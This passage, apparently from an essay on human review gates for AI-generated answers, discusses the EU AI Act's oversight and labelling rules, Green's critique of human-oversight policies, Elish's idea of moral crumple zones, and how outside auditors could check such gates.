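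It also helps if companies make different mistakes in review, because people can then read elsewhere what one company holds back. But one company with lax review is enough to let out weapons instructions, so companies should share strict criteria for the few most dangerous subjects and decide separately about everything else.

### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but this doesn't have to mean reading each output before release. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's draft of the article, which Laux analysed, required overseers to be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. It didn't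 specify what qualifications overseers needed. Laux notes that if a stop button were enough to comply, the requirement would be very weak.

The draft was stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, which is close to a review gate. Laux notes that the draft did not explain why this use in particular needed two people.

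The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products and reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

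Article 50(4), by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2026. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The police and other authorities are also exempt where the law allows them to use such text to fight crime.

In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar, having another AI system edit the text or approving it after a quick look doesn't count. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the reviewer signs off, the exemption lapses, just as an approval tied to a digest would. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility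 and how to contact them.

The rule covers a storm warning that a weather institute posts online, but not a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user or a consultant's advice to a client. It would therefore not cover the methadone answer. The rule also allows anyone to publish unreviewed text with a label, so the weather institute can post its warning immediately. A publisher can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

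The choice between review and a label is reasonable when a warning is urgent. But the standard is weak because it describes how people should review a text without setting a minimum for how many errors they must catch. The doctors who missed two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies had relevant knowledge and read the drafts. If similar doctors reviewed a public article about diets, it could probably appear without a label. Readers would then not be told that AI was involved, even though the review might have missed most of the mistakes.

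### Laws that assume people can do the job

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents by the kind of oversight they call for and compared them with research on what people can do.

| What the policy does | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a computer | 20 | A person who approves everything is enough to avoid the restriction |
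| Stresses that people may overrule the computer | 14 | People often overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overruled a computer's recommendation to release defendants before trial. Judges also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

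Green's other complaint is that a promise of human oversight makes people accept tools they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. Likewise, if a company wouldn't release unreviewed answers about methadone because too many are wrong, it shouldn't release reviewed ones until it knows how many of the errors its reviewers catch.

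Green's evidence mostly concerns scores and predictions about people, which are unusually hard to check. He argues that judging a prediction's quality is harder than making the prediction, but this doesn't hold for an answer that a reviewer can compare with a published table. He also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that people may do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's. His survey is therefore a good reason to test reviewers, but not to stop using them.

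Green would require a government agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Applied to a review gate, this is a more practical version of the public vote on an oracle's questions. The public would decide once on the criteria for release and the error rates it will accept, without seeing secret questions or delaying urgent ones. The company would need new approval when it changed the criteria or replaced the model.

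### Who gets the blame?

Requiring human oversight can also shift blame onto people who had little control. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. For example, in 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level and managers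 had ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

The 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is closer to a review gate, because the company paid a safety driver to watch the system and step in. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge the company. She may well have been careless, but she hadn't decided to turn off the emergency braking or to rely on one person's attention for hours at a time.

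Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had spent months looking into the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault.

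A review gate could easily become a moral crumple zone, because its records show who approved each answer. In the worked example, 167 reviewers together release ten bad answers a day, so each releases one about every 17 working days. After any disaster, the company could produce a reviewer's name and a record of her mistake, even if she was as careful as her colleagues. Reviewers who expect this will protect themselves by holding more answers.

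People should instead be accountable for what they control. A reviewer should answer for approving something she didn't open. The executives who chose the system, the daily quota and the number of reviewers should answer for the overall error rate, because only they can change it. The EU guidelines on Article 50(4) are mostly consistent with this. In their examples, a newspaper's publisher, a research centre or a public agency holds editorial responsibility. Whoever holds it must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have.

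Responsibility is harder to divide when the AI system does the analysis. Relins and Birks point out that when a police tool gave only a score, the tool's output was clearly separate from the officer's judgment. An officer who signs a four-page analysis written by a language model takes responsibility for choices about evidence that she may not know the model made.

### Could an outside auditor check a gate?

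A company has reasons to report that its gate works, so someone else should check. Requiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee a real check, because the auditor may only read the company's written procedures. Those could be excellent even if the delivery software sends out rejected answers.

An auditor checking the review process needs a complete log of released and held answers. She must choose the sample herself, since the company could leave out embarrassing answers. She also needs permission to plant errors without warning the reviewers and to test whether a rejected answer can still reach a user. She needs specialists in each subject, because an expert in company accounts can't tell whether a methadone dose is safe.

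Auditors might need to read 15,000 answers to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000. At six minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours, or about 250 working days for one person who reads for six hours a day. A week-long audit can test the software and measure excessive caution, but it can't show that serious errors are rare.

The auditor's independence matters as much as her access. Laux warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for repeat business may avoid upsetting them. He suggests replacing auditors regularly, but acknowledges that they would then have less time to build expertise. A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. An auditor could then work on the same subject for years while moving between companies.

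Auditors, like reviewers, would be able to read held answers and use them. They should therefore read the most dangerous answers on the company's premises, under the same rules against trading and copying that apply to reviewers.

Someone also needs the power to act on what the auditor finds. Relins and Birks recommend a national body with the independence and authority to decide when police forces may use general-purpose AI. A comparable body could suspend a gate that failed its audit until the company had repaired it. If no outside body had that power, the company that failed the audit would decide whether to keep releasing answers.
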